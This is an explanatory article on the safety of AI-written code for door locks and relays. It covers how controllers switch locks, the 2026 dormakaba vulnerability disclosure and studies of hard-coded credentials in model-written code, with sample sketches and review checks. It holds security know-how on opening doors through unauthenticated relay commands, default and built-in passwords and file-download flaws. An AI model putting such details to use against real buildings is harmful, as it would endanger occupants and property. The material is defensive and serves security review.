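# Safety Risks of AI-Written Code for Door Locks and Relays

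## How a door controller decides to release a lock

A language model is an AI system that produces text, including program code, from a written request. Some of that code now runs on small computers that control physical equipment, such as the lock on an office door or the motor of a conveyor. The computer usually does this through a relay, an electrically operated switch that lets a low-power circuit turn a larger current on or off. If the code is wrong, a lock can open for a stranger or stay shut while people inside are trying to leave.

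As far as public sources show, nobody has yet traced a break-in or an entrapment to model-written lock code (code that a model produced, even if a person edited it later), and nobody has published a benchmark specifically for locks. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from locks that people programmed and factory machines that models programmed. Judging how well it applies to a door requires some knowledge of how the door works.

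### From the card to the relay

*The Basics of Physical Access Control* (Brennan, 2024), a primer for the Security Industry Association, lists six parts in a basic system. The person carries a credential, such as a card, fob or phone. A reader is mounted beside the door, and a locking device holds the door shut. A door position switch in the frame detects whether the door is open. A request-to-exit device, such as a push bar or motion sensor, is on the inside. The controller is a small computer that connects to all the other parts and runs the program.

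When an employee holds a card to the reader, the reader sends the card's data to the controller as a string of ones and zeros. Stockenreitner and Schober explain in *Hands-Free Lockpicking* that in many systems this data is only an identity number. In others, the card must first answer a challenge from the reader. The controller looks up the number and checks whether the cardholder may use that door at that time. If so, it switches a relay for a few seconds to release the lock and adds an entry to its log. A keypad sends the typed digits to the controller, which compares them with a stored code.

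Systems differ in where they keep the list of permitted people. *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US government guide, describes a control panel that makes the access decision and a central server that enrols users and logs events. Some controllers need that server for every decision, while others work without it. Stockenreitner and Schober also describe "offline" locks, which store credentials in local memory and send their logs once a connection returns. If the network fails, a controller with no list of its own can only refuse everybody or admit everybody.

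A command sent over the network can also trigger the relay. The dormakaba door controllers that Stockenreitner and Schober examined accept such commands, and the two researchers found more than 20 vulnerabilities in the system, some of which let an attacker open arbitrary doors. Even without a network, the controller belongs on the secured side of the wall, because anyone who can reach the relay's wires can usually release the lock without a card.

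### What the relay does to the lock

A typical relay has a coil and three terminals: common, normally open and normally closed. "Normally" means "with no current in the coil". In that state, the common terminal connects to the normally closed one. When the program energises the coil, the common terminal connects to the normally open one instead. An installer can therefore wire a lock to receive power only while the relay is on, or only while the relay is off. The same line of code switches the relay in both cases, so its effect on the door depends on wiring that does not appear in the program.

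The right wiring depends on the lock. The US National Institutes of Health bulletin *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) defines a fail-safe lock as one that is unlocked without power and a fail-secure lock as one that is locked without power. Both terms describe the outside of the door. A fail-secure lock keeps a building closed through a power cut. As iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) points out, a fail-safe lock on an exterior door lets anyone in while the power is off.

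A magnetic lock is an electromagnet on the frame that holds a steel plate on the door. It comes only in a fail-safe version, according to Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, because the magnet can't hold the plate without current. A wiring diagram from the manufacturer Securitron shows the usual arrangement, in which the magnet draws power through the common and normally closed contacts of the access system's relay. To unlock the door, the program energises the relay, which opens the contacts, cuts the current to the magnet and releases the plate.

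### Keeping people out and letting people leave

A door lock has to keep out people who don't have permission to enter and let the people inside get out. On most doors, someone inside can press a lever or push bar that retracts the latch mechanically, whatever the electronics are doing. A magnetic lock has no latch, so the same current that keeps an intruder out also keeps an employee in. If something breaks, the door would need to stay locked to keep intruders out but unlock to let people leave.

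At NIH, the fire marshal's division has authority over life safety, and a separate division has authority over physical security. The bulletin tells designers to coordinate with both. Its general rule for high-value or hazardous areas is a fail-secure lock that still meets exit requirements.

In US workplaces, OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* requires that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without a key. For magnetic locks that a sensor releases, the US model building codes also require a push button beside the door. Pressing the button must cut the lock's power directly, independent of the other electronics (Locksmith Ledger, *Electromagnetic Locks*, 2019), so a crashed program cannot keep anyone locked in.

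An interlock prevents one action while another condition holds. Clean rooms use interlocks to keep both doors of a vestibule from being open at once. If somebody props the first door open, a person in the vestibule cannot use the second. According to Locksmith Ledger, local officials may require emergency override switches for this reason.

### The scan

A control program runs in a loop, many times a second. The clearest example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs conveyors, presses and sometimes doors. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe its cycle, called a scan, in *PLCWorld*. The PLC reads its inputs, runs the whole program once using those inputs and whatever it retained from the previous scan, and then sets its outputs. The equipment responds, and the PLC reads the new state from its sensors at the start of the next scan.

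A door controller with a 20-millisecond scan might turn the relay on and start a five-second timer when it finds a valid code. On each of the next 249 scans, it finds the timer still running and leaves the relay on, while continuing to read the keypad, the door switch and the network. After 250 scans, the timer runs out and the controller turns the relay off. The microcontrollers on hobby boards use a similar loop, though it usually doesn't repeat at a fixed interval.

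An output is only a command, and the equipment may not have carried it out. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model-written program that tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the commands came in the right order. A lock program can make the same mistake. If someone has wedged the door open with a chair, the program still restores the magnet's current after five seconds and records the door as locked. It can detect the error only by reading the door position switch.

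### An example door

An office door might have a magnetic lock that holds only while it has power. Energising a relay cuts that power and unlocks the door. A microcontroller drives the relay and connects to a keypad and the network. The exit button and the fire alarm cut the magnet's supply through their own wiring.

| Event | Relay coil | Magnet | Door from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | Off | Powered | Locked |
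| Valid code | On for five seconds | Unpowered for five seconds | Open |
| Microcontroller alone loses power | Off | Powered | Locked |
| Exit button or fire alarm | On or off | Unpowered | Open |
| Magnet's supply fails | On or off | Unpowered | Open |

The last row is the price of a fail-safe lock, and no program can change it. Everything else about the door should satisfy eight requirements:

1. A valid code or an authenticated command (one whose sender has proved its identity) opens the door for five seconds.
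2. No other request from outside opens it.
3. The exit button and the fire alarm free the door even if the software has stopped.
4. Five wrong codes block the keypad for five minutes, without affecting exit.
5. The program contains no secret, and each unit has its own.
6. After a reset the door stays locked from outside until a new valid request arrives.
7. Losing the network neither opens the door nor disables local codes.
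8. The controller logs every opening.

Requirement 3 is met mostly through wiring, which complicates requirement 8. If the exit button cuts the magnet's current without involving the microcontroller, the program has no record that the door opened unless it reads the door position switch or a second contact on the button. A request for "a keypad lock that opens for five seconds" specifies half of requirement 1 and leaves the rest to the model.

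### How a model comes to write the program

Hobbyists do make requests roughly like that. *DIY Smart Code Lock*, a project on the maker site Hackaday, describes a code lock that a vocational school student built for a final exam. A mentor adapted the display library, and the student developed the working part of the code with a free AI client. Newer tools do more of the work. In August 2026, Arduino, whose boards many beginners start with, added to its App Lab software an AI agent that creates and edits files, runs the program and interprets the errors (Arduino, 2026).

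Sources differ on how established AI is among companies that make embedded software (the programs inside devices). *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026), a study of ten senior experts at four companies, treats the current wave as the first time these companies have used AI in safety-critical work. But Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports a survey by the security firm RunSafe in which 83% of respondents had put AI-generated code into production systems. That figure includes people who had done so only in limited cases, so it probably overstates how routine the practice is.

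Some AI tools are made specifically for PLC code. Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026 after a pilot with more than 100 companies. The agent writes PLC code inside Siemens's engineering software, and Siemens says it validates its output before an engineer sees it. Siemens also says that since June, engineers have been able to describe a machine's stations, devices and behaviour in plain language and get back a complete project. None of the firms that Siemens names makes door locks, though code that releases a door is similar to code that turns on a conveyor.

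### Why a working demonstration proves little

The person who asked for the code may struggle to judge it. *Creating an Arduino Demo With No Coding Experience Using AI* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a first attempt at a device that shows temperature as a colour. Abbasi manages projects at the chip maker Espressif but had never programmed a board. The AI's code looked complete and, after some errors, built cleanly, but the light stayed red whatever the temperature. One cause was a sensor connected to the wrong pins, a fault outside the program. "I didn't understand the code I was running," Abbasi writes. The failure was visible, so Abbasi kept looking until the light showed the right colour.

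Most faults in a lock program have no such symptom. The student's lock works in its demonstration, where the right code turns the display green for five seconds and the wrong one turns it red. But the device also creates a Wi-Fi network through which a phone can open the lock or change the master password, and that network's password is written into the program as "12345678". Either the student or the AI could have chosen it. A demonstration at the keypad would look the same with a strong password, so it cannot reveal a breach of requirement 5. The project also used only the display module, with no lock attached, and its description says that a real installation would need a relay as well.

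Code that people copy from tutorials can have similar gaps. In *ESP32 - Keypad Door Lock*, a correct password switches the relay on, and the program then pauses for 20 seconds before switching it off. The pause blocks the main loop, so the program reads no keys and could not react to a door switch if there were one. After a wrong password, it prints a message and accepts another attempt at once. Someone who tests the lock with the right code, and perhaps a wrong one, would see the expected result each time. An intruder who enters one code every three seconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about eight hours. The five-minute block in requirement 4 would increase that to about a week.

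## The dormakaba door controller flaws disclosed in 2026

Expensive commercial locks can have the same kinds of security gaps as a hobbyist's. On 26 January 2026, the security consultancy SEC Consult published details of flaws that Stockenreitner and Schober had found in the access system from the Swiss manufacturer dormakaba. The disclosure does not attribute any of the code to AI, and some of it is more than 18 years old. The case is still relevant because it shows what happens when the software controlling a real door's relay has a built-in password or lacks a check.

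### How the researchers got hold of the system

The system consists of a central Windows server running the exos 9300 management software and door controllers called Access Managers. Each Access Manager has three relays and usually sits close to the doors it controls. The researchers tested the older K5 generation, which runs Windows CE, and the newer K7 generation, which runs Linux. They connected an electric lock to one of the relays.

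Most of the customers are large European companies, including energy providers, logistics firms and airport operators. SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms* cites dormakaba as saying that "a few thousand" customers are potentially affected and that a small subset of them have high security requirements.

Independent researchers seldom get to test products like this, because they can't buy one in a shop and second-hand parts are mostly useless without the licensed server software. SEC Consult had a complete system only because it had chosen dormakaba for its own Vienna office in 2017. After the firm moved out in 2023, the researchers dismantled the old installation and rebuilt it as a test bench. Their first findings date from March 2024. A lock may therefore have no published flaws only because nobody outside the manufacturer has looked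 for them.

### Relay commands from anyone on the network

The most direct attack used the interface through which the central server controls the Access Managers. The researchers chose "Release door once" in the management software and recorded the message sent over the network. It was in plain text and contained the controller's identifier, the output to switch and the command, but nothing to prove who had sent it. When they sent the same message from another computer, the relay clicked again. An attacker would need the identifier, but identifiers are easy to guess because they follow a fixed pattern and contain a number that increases from one to the next.

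Stockenreitner and Schober's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Access Manager* explains that, besides releasing a door for a few seconds, anyone on the network could use the same interface to hold all the connected doors open permanently, remove conditions that depended on the alarm system, or reassign the controller's inputs and outputs. The researchers focused on getting in, and they report no case of anyone being unable to get out. But if an installer had wired an exit button to one of the controller's inputs instead of into the lock's power supply, reassigning that input could presumably disable the button.

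INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59097* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, classifies this flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. The flaw breaks requirement 2 of the example door, and a working demonstration would not have revealed it.

### Passwords inside the program

An attacker could also open doors through the central server. Security staff can call up a building plan that shows which doors are open and lets them release a door. The service behind the plan requires a login, but the researchers decompiled the server's programs (turned them back into readable source code) and found working usernames and passwords inside.

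Stockenreitner and Schober count four such accounts in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Kaba exos 9300*, though their blog post gives five. The code labelled them as legacy accounts, but the software still used them and sent their passwords across the network unencrypted. An attacker could get a password from a copy of the program or by listening to the traffic. The researchers wrote a script that logged in with one of these accounts and released whichever door they specified.

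*CVE-2025-59091 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the flaw as a use of hard-coded credentials. The entry's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 comes from SEC Consult, and NVD has not added its own. The score seems about right to me for a fault that lets a stranger open any door in a building, because a customer who chose strong passwords everywhere else would still have had these accounts.

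The software contained other fixed secrets, including the key that scrambled users' PINs, which was the same in every installation. It calculated the server's database password by a fixed method from the computer's name and a stored value that any user of that computer could read. Although the password differed between installations and so might appear to meet requirement 5, that each unit has its own secret, anyone who knew the method and could log on to the server could calculate it.

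### Passwords that should have changed

The Access Manager has a web page for changing its settings, and the default password for that page is "admin". The K5 never requires the owner to change it, and the K7 requires it only with later firmware (the software stored in the device). During security assessments for customers, Stockenreitner and Schober found many systems that certified installers had set up on the older hardware, and every one still had the default password. Someone who logged in could export the controller's database, which on the K5 held card numbers and PINs in plain text.

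dormakaba had planned better password protection for the K7. On first start, a script was supposed to give the Linux administrator account, which has full control of the device, a random password in place of the factory one. But the script checked the date first. If the year was earlier than 2022, it treated the clock as unset and stopped, leaving the factory password in place.

A controller's clock may start in 1970 if the device has never received the time, if someone has changed the clock's battery, or after a factory reset. The researchers found controllers in use that still had the factory password. A comment in the script describes the date check as something to remove later.

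The random password came from the operating system's random number generator, which doesn't need the date. Even if another part of the script needed the date, the script could have kept remote login off until the clock was right. On a test bench with the correct time, the step would have worked.

### A demonstration server in a finished product

The settings web page runs on CompactWebServer, an open-source program that its developer published more than 18 years ago as a demonstration for Windows CE. It was unsuitable for production use. The researchers don't explain why dormakaba chose it, but it would have been convenient because the K5 also ran Windows CE and the server was written in C#, like much of dormakaba's own code. When dormakaba moved to Linux for the K7, it kept almost all the old components, including the web server, and ran them through a compatibility layer.

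The controller's web server accepted requests for files outside its own folder, so anyone on the network could download most files on the controller without logging in, including the database of cards and PINs. Requests for certain other files crashed the server for about a minute. The controller also identified logged-in users only by their network address, so anyone sharing that address, as on some company VPNs, was treated as logged in too.

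dormakaba had already fixed the file download flaw before SEC Consult reported it. The researchers rediscovered it because one of their devices had never received the update.

A language model that reproduces tutorial code could put a product in a similar position, though the dormakaba case isn't evidence of how often models do this. In both cases, somebody writes code to show how a thing works and leaves out protections that a demonstration doesn't need, and somebody else then runs it where strangers can reach it. The keypad tutorial with the 20-second pause is a reasonable lesson in switching a relay, but its code would make a poor lock whether a person or a model copied it.

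The analogy is weaker for tracing the code's origin. CompactWebServer was a complete, named component, and its name still appeared in the controller's replies to web requests, so the researchers or anyone at dormakaba could look up its history. Model-written code usually has no name attached, so a reviewer may have no original project to look up and no way to hear about flaws that others find in it. People who ask a model for a lock program may also each get a different one, so no single update can repair them all. However, they can ask the model to add the missing checks, and it may do so.

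### What an attacker needed

Most of the attacks required a connection to the network used by the controllers or the central server, but a few required physical access. Stockenreitner and Schober describe one of these in *UART Leaking Sensitive Data in dormakaba registration unit 9002 (PIN pad)* and rate it medium severity. A person could pull the PIN pad off the wall without tools and attach a small device that captured every PIN entered.

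dormakaba told SecurityWeek that exploitation "would only be possible from within the customer's own protected network". That was not true of every installation. Using search engines that index internet-connected devices, the researchers found a few dozen Access Managers that anyone could reach from the internet, and most of them exposed the interface that controls the relays. The researchers suspect configuration mistakes or forgotten test systems, and they reported the devices to dormakaba.

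An intruder may also be able to get onto a protected network from the public side of a door. Some companies add a fingerprint reader there, beside the card reader, and connect it to the internal network by a cable that an intruder can reach by unscrewing the reader. Many buildings also have all their controllers on one network, so a connection in the visitors' area can reach the controller for the server room. The researchers say that both problems affect other manufacturers' systems too. They also saw Access Managers under benches in the check-in area of a large European airport, although dormakaba requires installers to put them in a secured area.

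dormakaba says it knows of no case in which anyone exploited the flaws. That is somewhat reassuring, but a break-in of this kind would be hard to recognise. A door that opens on command shows no damage. Another unauthenticated interface, on the central server, let anyone on the network add false entries to the access log, with any badge number and any date. An intruder could have made an entry look like an employee's normal visit.

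### From report to publication

SEC Consult first wrote to dormakaba on 2 April 2024 and got no answer. A week later, two of the company's general contact addresses replied that they weren't responsible for Austrian customers. The researchers reached the right people and submitted their report on 12 April, and dormakaba confirmed all the vulnerabilities on 7 May. dormakaba's *Security Advisories* (2026) dates all three of its notices 26 January 2026, almost 22 months after the first email.

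The delay was partly due to further critical flaws, this time in the K7, which the researchers reported to dormakaba in November 2024. A company spokesperson told the German news site heise (*Access control systems*) that dormakaba had closed the flaws gradually through standard releases and had run field tests with selected customers. Some caution is reasonable, since a faulty update could leave a building's doors stuck. dormakaba worked directly with major customers during this period, but everyone else had no public warning to check their settings.

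Those settings mattered because the control interface had protections that customers could turn on but that were off by default. On the K5, customers could set up IPsec, which authenticates and encrypts network traffic. On the K7, they could use mutual TLS, in which the server and the controller each prove their identity with a digital certificate.

dormakaba took some time to settle on this as the remedy. It told the researchers that it couldn't remove the interface, because many other parts of the system relied on it, and proposed ordinary TLS encryption. The researchers objected that an attacker could open an encrypted connection and send the same command. Encryption stops other people from reading a message, but the controller still has to find out who sent it. dormakaba then proposed mutual TLS, and later told them that it was already available. The K5's hardware is too weak to run it.

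The older controller generally came off worse in the repairs:

| Flaw | K5 (older) | K7 (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Relay commands without authentication | All versions affected; IPsec needs manual setup | Fixed in firmware 06.00; earlier versions need manual setup |
| Default web password | No forced change | Forced change from firmware 04.07.268 |
| File downloads without a login | Fixed in firmware 04.05.21 | Fixed in firmware 04.05.16 |
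| Factory password kept when the clock is unset | Not affected | Fixed in firmware 05.01.88 |
| Unencrypted storage chip | All versions affected | Fixed in firmware 06.00 |

The researchers advise customers to replace the K5 as soon as possible. On the central server, version 4.4.1 fixes the flaw created by the built-in accounts, but other flaws, including the predictable database password, require manual changes even if the customer installs every update.

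Mutual TLS also needs careful setup. The researchers confirmed in a test that turning it on blocked their original attack. However, the controller checked only that a trusted authority had signed the sender's certificate, not whose certificate it was. An attacker who took over one Access Manager could therefore use its certificate to command all the others on the network. If a company used its general certificate authority for the doors, every computer in its Windows domain would have a certificate that the controllers accepted. The researchers recommend a separate authority for the door system, and dormakaba says it may improve the check in a future release.

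## Hard-coded credentials in model-written code

A hard-coded credential is a password, PIN or key written into the program itself, like the built-in accounts in dormakaba's server software. If somebody asks a model for the example door's program and doesn't mention where to keep the secrets, the core of the answer could look like this:

```cpp
const char* MASTER_PIN       = "4711";
const char* NETWORK_PASSWORD = "doorpass";

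void onPinEntered(const String& pin) {
  if (pin == MASTER_PIN) openForFiveSeconds();
}

void onNetworkCommand(const String& password) {
  if (password == NETWORK_PASSWORD) openForFiveSeconds();
}
```

The program works on the first try, but every lock that runs it has the same PIN. The owner can't change that PIN without editing the code and reloading it onto the lock. Anyone who gets a copy of the program can open all the doors.

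### Why models write secrets into programs

The task itself partly explains why models hard-code PINs. The program has to compare the typed digits with something, and the request doesn't supply a PIN or say where to store one. The model could ask, or write a setup procedure that nobody requested, but making up a value is shorter and lets the program run at once.

The hard-coded credential is often an obvious placeholder. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) shows model-written database connections with passwords such as "yourpassword", one of them under a comment with an instruction to adjust the settings. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of people's coding conversations with chatbots, found strings that looked like secrets in 1,380 conversations. Many of these strings were placeholders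 that the model had left for the user to fill in.

A placeholder password does little harm when the program sends it to another system. A real database will normally reject "yourpassword", so the programmer has to change it. In a lock, the program itself sets the correct PIN, so a placeholder of "1234" opens the door from the first day, and no error message alerts anyone to replace it.

The other common explanation is that models learn to hard-code credentials from public code, including tutorials. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes 20,656 web applications that models generated when asked for "production-ready" software. Each model reused its own set of secrets, and 1,182 of the applications contained the string "supersecretkey". Shared training material would explain why models from different companies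 produce the same string, but Invicti, which sells security scanning, did not trace the string to a source.

An older test comes closer to separating the possible causes. Leon (2024), in *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, asked popular models for code that used two online services, Slack and Stripe. Slack's documentation kept the key outside the program, while Stripe's put it in the code. Most of the models hard-coded the key even when the official example showed the safer way. Leon also found that GPT-4o hard-coded the key in a code editor's chat window but not when it edited a file in the same editor. The model's training can't explain that difference, so the surrounding tool and instructions must matter too.

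Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also gave four models further training on secure code, which removed more weaknesses than any change to the prompt. However, the training examples covered the same ten tasks as the test. The result shows that a model can learn to avoid these weaknesses, but not why it produced them.

Sometimes the user supplies the credential. *WildCode Revisited* found real keys in people's prompts, and a model may leave such a key in place. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 each answered 27 programming questions in which the user's code contained a hard-coded credential, and they pointed out the problem in only seven to nine cases. Newer models may warn people more often.

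### How often it happens

The available measurements come from web applications and general software, and none covers locks specifically. The most widely quoted figure is from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets and scans public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 2025, 3.2% of commits co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian identified the Claude Code commits by the co-author line the agent adds to each one. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts Claude Code commits the same way.

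The gap does not establish that using the model doubles the risk. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long as other commits, which left more room for a secret. More than half of GitHub's active developers made their first commit in 2025, and if beginners are especially likely to use Claude Code, their inexperience would raise its rate. Some developers will have pasted in the key themselves. The baseline covers all public commits, including those written with other AI assistants, so it does not isolate human-written code. GitGuardian itself warns that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure".

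The gap also closed during the year, as the Claude Code rate fell from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. The annual average of 3.2% is higher than the August peak of 3.1%, so GitGuardian must have counted the monthly and annual figures differently. The fall coincided with the release of a newer model, but shorter commits may explain part of it, since GitGuardian gives conflicting accounts of whether Claude Code commits were still longer than average by December.

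Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues had five models complete ten web-programming tasks in four languages, ten times each, and checked the 2,000 results with an automatic analyser. Hard-coded credentials made up 7.2% of the weaknesses found in Python, 17.7% in JavaScript, 18.5% in Go and 27.8% in Java. These are shares of weaknesses, not of programs. The researchers chose tasks meant to elicit known mistakes and had no human programmers for comparison.

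Two studies that compare models with people reach opposite results. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that hard-coded credentials were frequent in code from ChatGPT and DeepSeek-Coder but rare in human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found fewer hard-coded secrets in AI code than in human code.

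Mao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched each piece of AI code with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. This is a fairer comparison than GitGuardian's, but it covers only code that people kept and published. They may have removed any secrets first, and people who credit an AI tool may be more careful than those who don't.

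Both results could be right if models put many secrets in their first drafts and developers remove most of them, but nobody has shown that this happens. If it does, the risk for a lock depends heavily on whether someone who can read the code edits it before installation. A hobbyist who loads the first working version is running unedited code, much like the code tested in the laboratory studies. All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models may be lower.

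Model-written secrets may also be easier to guess than other hard-coded ones. An attacker normally needs a copy of the program to find the secret, but one who knows which passwords a model uses most often can try those. In one of the applications it generated, Invicti found the signing key "supersecretjwt", which the model that wrote the application used more than any other, and forged an administrator's login with it. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, so two separate lock makers could end up with the same master PIN.

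### What the secret opens

None of these rates measures how much damage a secret can do. A dispute over apartment locks in the United States shows how much that damage can vary. Chirp Systems makes an app that tenants use to open their doors, and KrebsOnSecurity estimates that about 50,000 homes used it. Matt Brown, an engineer whose building used the system, decompiled the Android app and found passwords and private keys in a file. He reported this to Chirp in March 2021.

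According to Brown, an attacker could use these credentials to connect to an online service run by the lock maker August, then list and unlock any door in any building that used the system. In a March 2024 advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10 and said that Chirp had not responded to its requests to work on the flaw.

The companies dispute this account. RealPage's *CVE-2024-2197*, a notice from Chirp's parent company, says that the password could change only the broadcast range of Bluetooth beacons at shared entrances. It adds that unlocking used a separate mechanism and that version 1.26.0 of the app fixed the problem. August told KrebsOnSecurity that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims.

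CISA revised its advisory after hearing from Chirp. CISA's *Chirp Systems Chirp Access (Update C)* (2024) describes a single password that someone in Bluetooth range could use to stop the app from detecting a nearby door. They couldn't use it to reconfigure the locks or door readers, and the severity score is now 4.3. NIST's *CVE-2024-2197 Detail* (2024) also lists a score of 2.3 on a newer version of the scale.

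The revised account is more specific and probably more accurate about that password. But it relies on information from Chirp, and it covers only one password, whereas Brown described several credentials. Chirp Systems' *Updated Statement on CISA Advisory ICSA-24-067-01* says that CISA found no vulnerabilities anywhere in Chirp's code that could give an attacker control of a door. The advisory makes no such claim about the rest of the code. Neither side has published a test on a real door that would resolve the disagreement.

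CISA's *Kastle Systems Access Control System* describes hard-coded credentials in another product's firmware. That flaw scores 9.2 on the newer scale, compared with 2.3 for Chirp's. A reviewer who finds a password therefore needs to work out what the password allows before deciding how serious the problem is. In the example door, both secrets release the lock, so both are serious.

### A separate secret for each unit

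To meet requirement 5, the example program has to read its secrets from a separate settings memory. This sketch uses Preferences, a library for ESP32 boards that keeps settings through a power cut:

```cpp
Preferences store;

void setup() {
  store.begin("door");
}

void onPinEntered(const String& pin) {
  if (!store.isKey("pin")) return;   // no PIN yet: stay locked
  if (pin == store.getString("pin")) openForFiveSeconds();
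}

void onSetupButton() {               // inside the housing, on the secured side
  store.putString("pin", askForNewPin());
  store.putString("netpass", makeRandomPassword());
  showOnce(store.getString("netpass"));
}
```

The installer presses a button inside the housing and chooses a PIN. The controller then generates its own network password and displays it once. Pressing the button again replaces both, for instance after an employee leaves. The sketch omits the check on network commands, which reads its password from the same memory.

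The line that checks for a missing PIN is easy to leave out. On a new unit, `getString` returns empty text, so without that line, somebody could open the door by pressing Enter without typing any digits. For the same reason, `askForNewPin` must reject an empty PIN. A model might instead write `getString("pin", "1234")`, which uses 1234 whenever no PIN is stored. The program would then have a hard-coded PIN again, although it would appear to keep the PIN outside the code, and erasing the settings would bring 1234 back into use.

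Generating a random password for each unit can also fail. On many Arduino boards, the standard random function produces the same sequence after every start unless the program gives it a different starting value, so two new units could generate the same password.

Once the secrets are in settings memory, a copy of the source code or an update file can no longer be used to open any door, and a stolen PIN opens only one. Somebody who removes that controller from the wall and reads its memory chip can still get the PIN. Storing a hash (a scrambled form that can't be reversed directly) helps very little with a four-digit PIN, because a computer can hash all 10,000 possibilities almost instantly and see which one matches.

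Some chips can encrypt their memory with a key that never leaves the chip. That stops an attacker from reading the memory from outside, provided each unit has a different key. But the running program can still read its own settings, so a flaw that lets a stranger download files or run commands may expose the PIN. Encryption also doesn't prevent a colleague from learning the PIN by watching someone type it.

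### Why scanners miss a PIN

A secret scanner automatically searches code for passwords and keys. The simplest method is to look for known formats, because many online services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length. Detectors for particular services produced 55.4% of GitGuardian's findings in 2025. The rest were "generic" secrets such as passwords, which have no fixed format.

A scanner can find generic secrets by measuring how random a string looks. A common measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each distinct character's share of the string. A random 40-character key usually scores well above 4 bits per character. The PIN "4711" scores 1.5, and no four-character string can score more than 2. Lowering the threshold enough to catch every PIN would also flag ordinary numbers throughout the program, including the 5000 milliseconds for which the relay stays on.

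Trained classifiers can also use the surrounding text. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) passes code through GPT-2, an early language model, and trains a small classifier on the output. Such a classifier might flag a variable called `MASTER_PIN`, but it would have much less evidence if the variable were called `code`.

Classifiers may also discard placeholders to avoid false alarms. *WildCode Revisited* trained its classifier on artificial examples in which the real secrets were long, random-looking strings. That makes sense for online services, but a placeholder in lock code may be the PIN that opens the door.

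Some scanners test a suspected key by trying it on the service that issued it. No such service exists for a door PIN, and GitGuardian says generic secrets can't be validated this way. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a lock program contains no PIN. GitGuardian's leak rates presumably leave out most PINs as well.

### What a reviewer can check

To find a PIN that a scanner misses, a reviewer can start at the code that triggers the relay and work backward. Every path to `openForFiveSeconds` passes through some comparison, and the reviewer can trace where the expected value comes from. If the value is written in the program, it is a hard-coded credential, whatever the variable is called.

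*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) lists hard-coded passwords and keys among the standard attack routes for firmware. The reviewer should search the compiled firmware as well as the source, because the build process may add a library's default account or a test configuration that doesn't appear in the main source files. A tool such as `strings` lists the readable text in the compiled file, which would normally include the PIN "4711". If the program stores the PIN as a number, it becomes the two bytes 67 12 on an ESP32, and a text search won't find it. The reviewer then has to search for those bytes or rely on the source.

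Comparing two units catches some of what these searches miss. The reviewer sets up two new controllers in the normal way, gives them different PINs and tries each unit's PIN and network password on the other. Neither should work. An old PIN should stop working when it is changed, and once the settings are erased, no PIN should open the door until somebody sets a new one.

A reviewer with access to the memory chips can then compare the contents of the two units. The program area should be the same in both, and every lock with that firmware shares any working credential found there. The stored secrets should differ, but so would passwords calculated from the serial numbers, which would be as predictable as dormakaba's database password. The reviewer therefore also has to read the code that generates the secrets.

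Deleting a secret from the current source code doesn't remove it from locks already installed, and it may remain in older versions of the file in the project's history. GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked in 2022 and found that 64% of those valid at the time still worked in January 2026. To replace a PIN like the one in the first program, the owner would have to load new firmware onto every lock.

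## Missing checks on what the controller receives

A controller with its own secret can still open the door at the wrong moment, or for too long, if it acts on messages without checking them properly. Input validation means checking that received data has an allowed form, length, range and sender before acting on it. dormakaba's relay interface didn't check the sender. A model can leave out any of the other checks, and nobody will notice as long as an authorized person sends a valid command.

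Suppose the owner of the example door wants it to stay open longer for deliveries, and asks a model to let a network command set the time. The answer could look like this:

```cpp
void onNetworkCommand(const String& password, const String& seconds) {
  if (password != store.getString("netpass")) return;
  unsigned long openMs = seconds.toInt() * 1000;
  openFor(openMs);
}
```

The function checks the password, but it accepts any text as the number of seconds and would also accept a recording of yesterday's command.

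### Six checks on one command

| Check | Rule for the example door | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Only someone with the key can produce a valid message | Anyone on the network opens the door |
| Freshness | Each message works once | Someone records a valid command and sends it again |
| Length | The message has exactly the expected number of bytes | A long message overwrites other data in memory |
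| Type | The opening time is a whole number | Letters become zero or some leftover value |
| Range | The opening time is 1 to 30 seconds | The door stays open for weeks |
| Attempts | Five failures cause a five-minute block | Someone tries every PIN |

The length check matters most in C, the language of much device firmware. A C program often reserves a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for an incoming message. If the program copies in a longer message without checking its length, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer. This may crash the controller or, in the worst case, let the sender run their own code on it.

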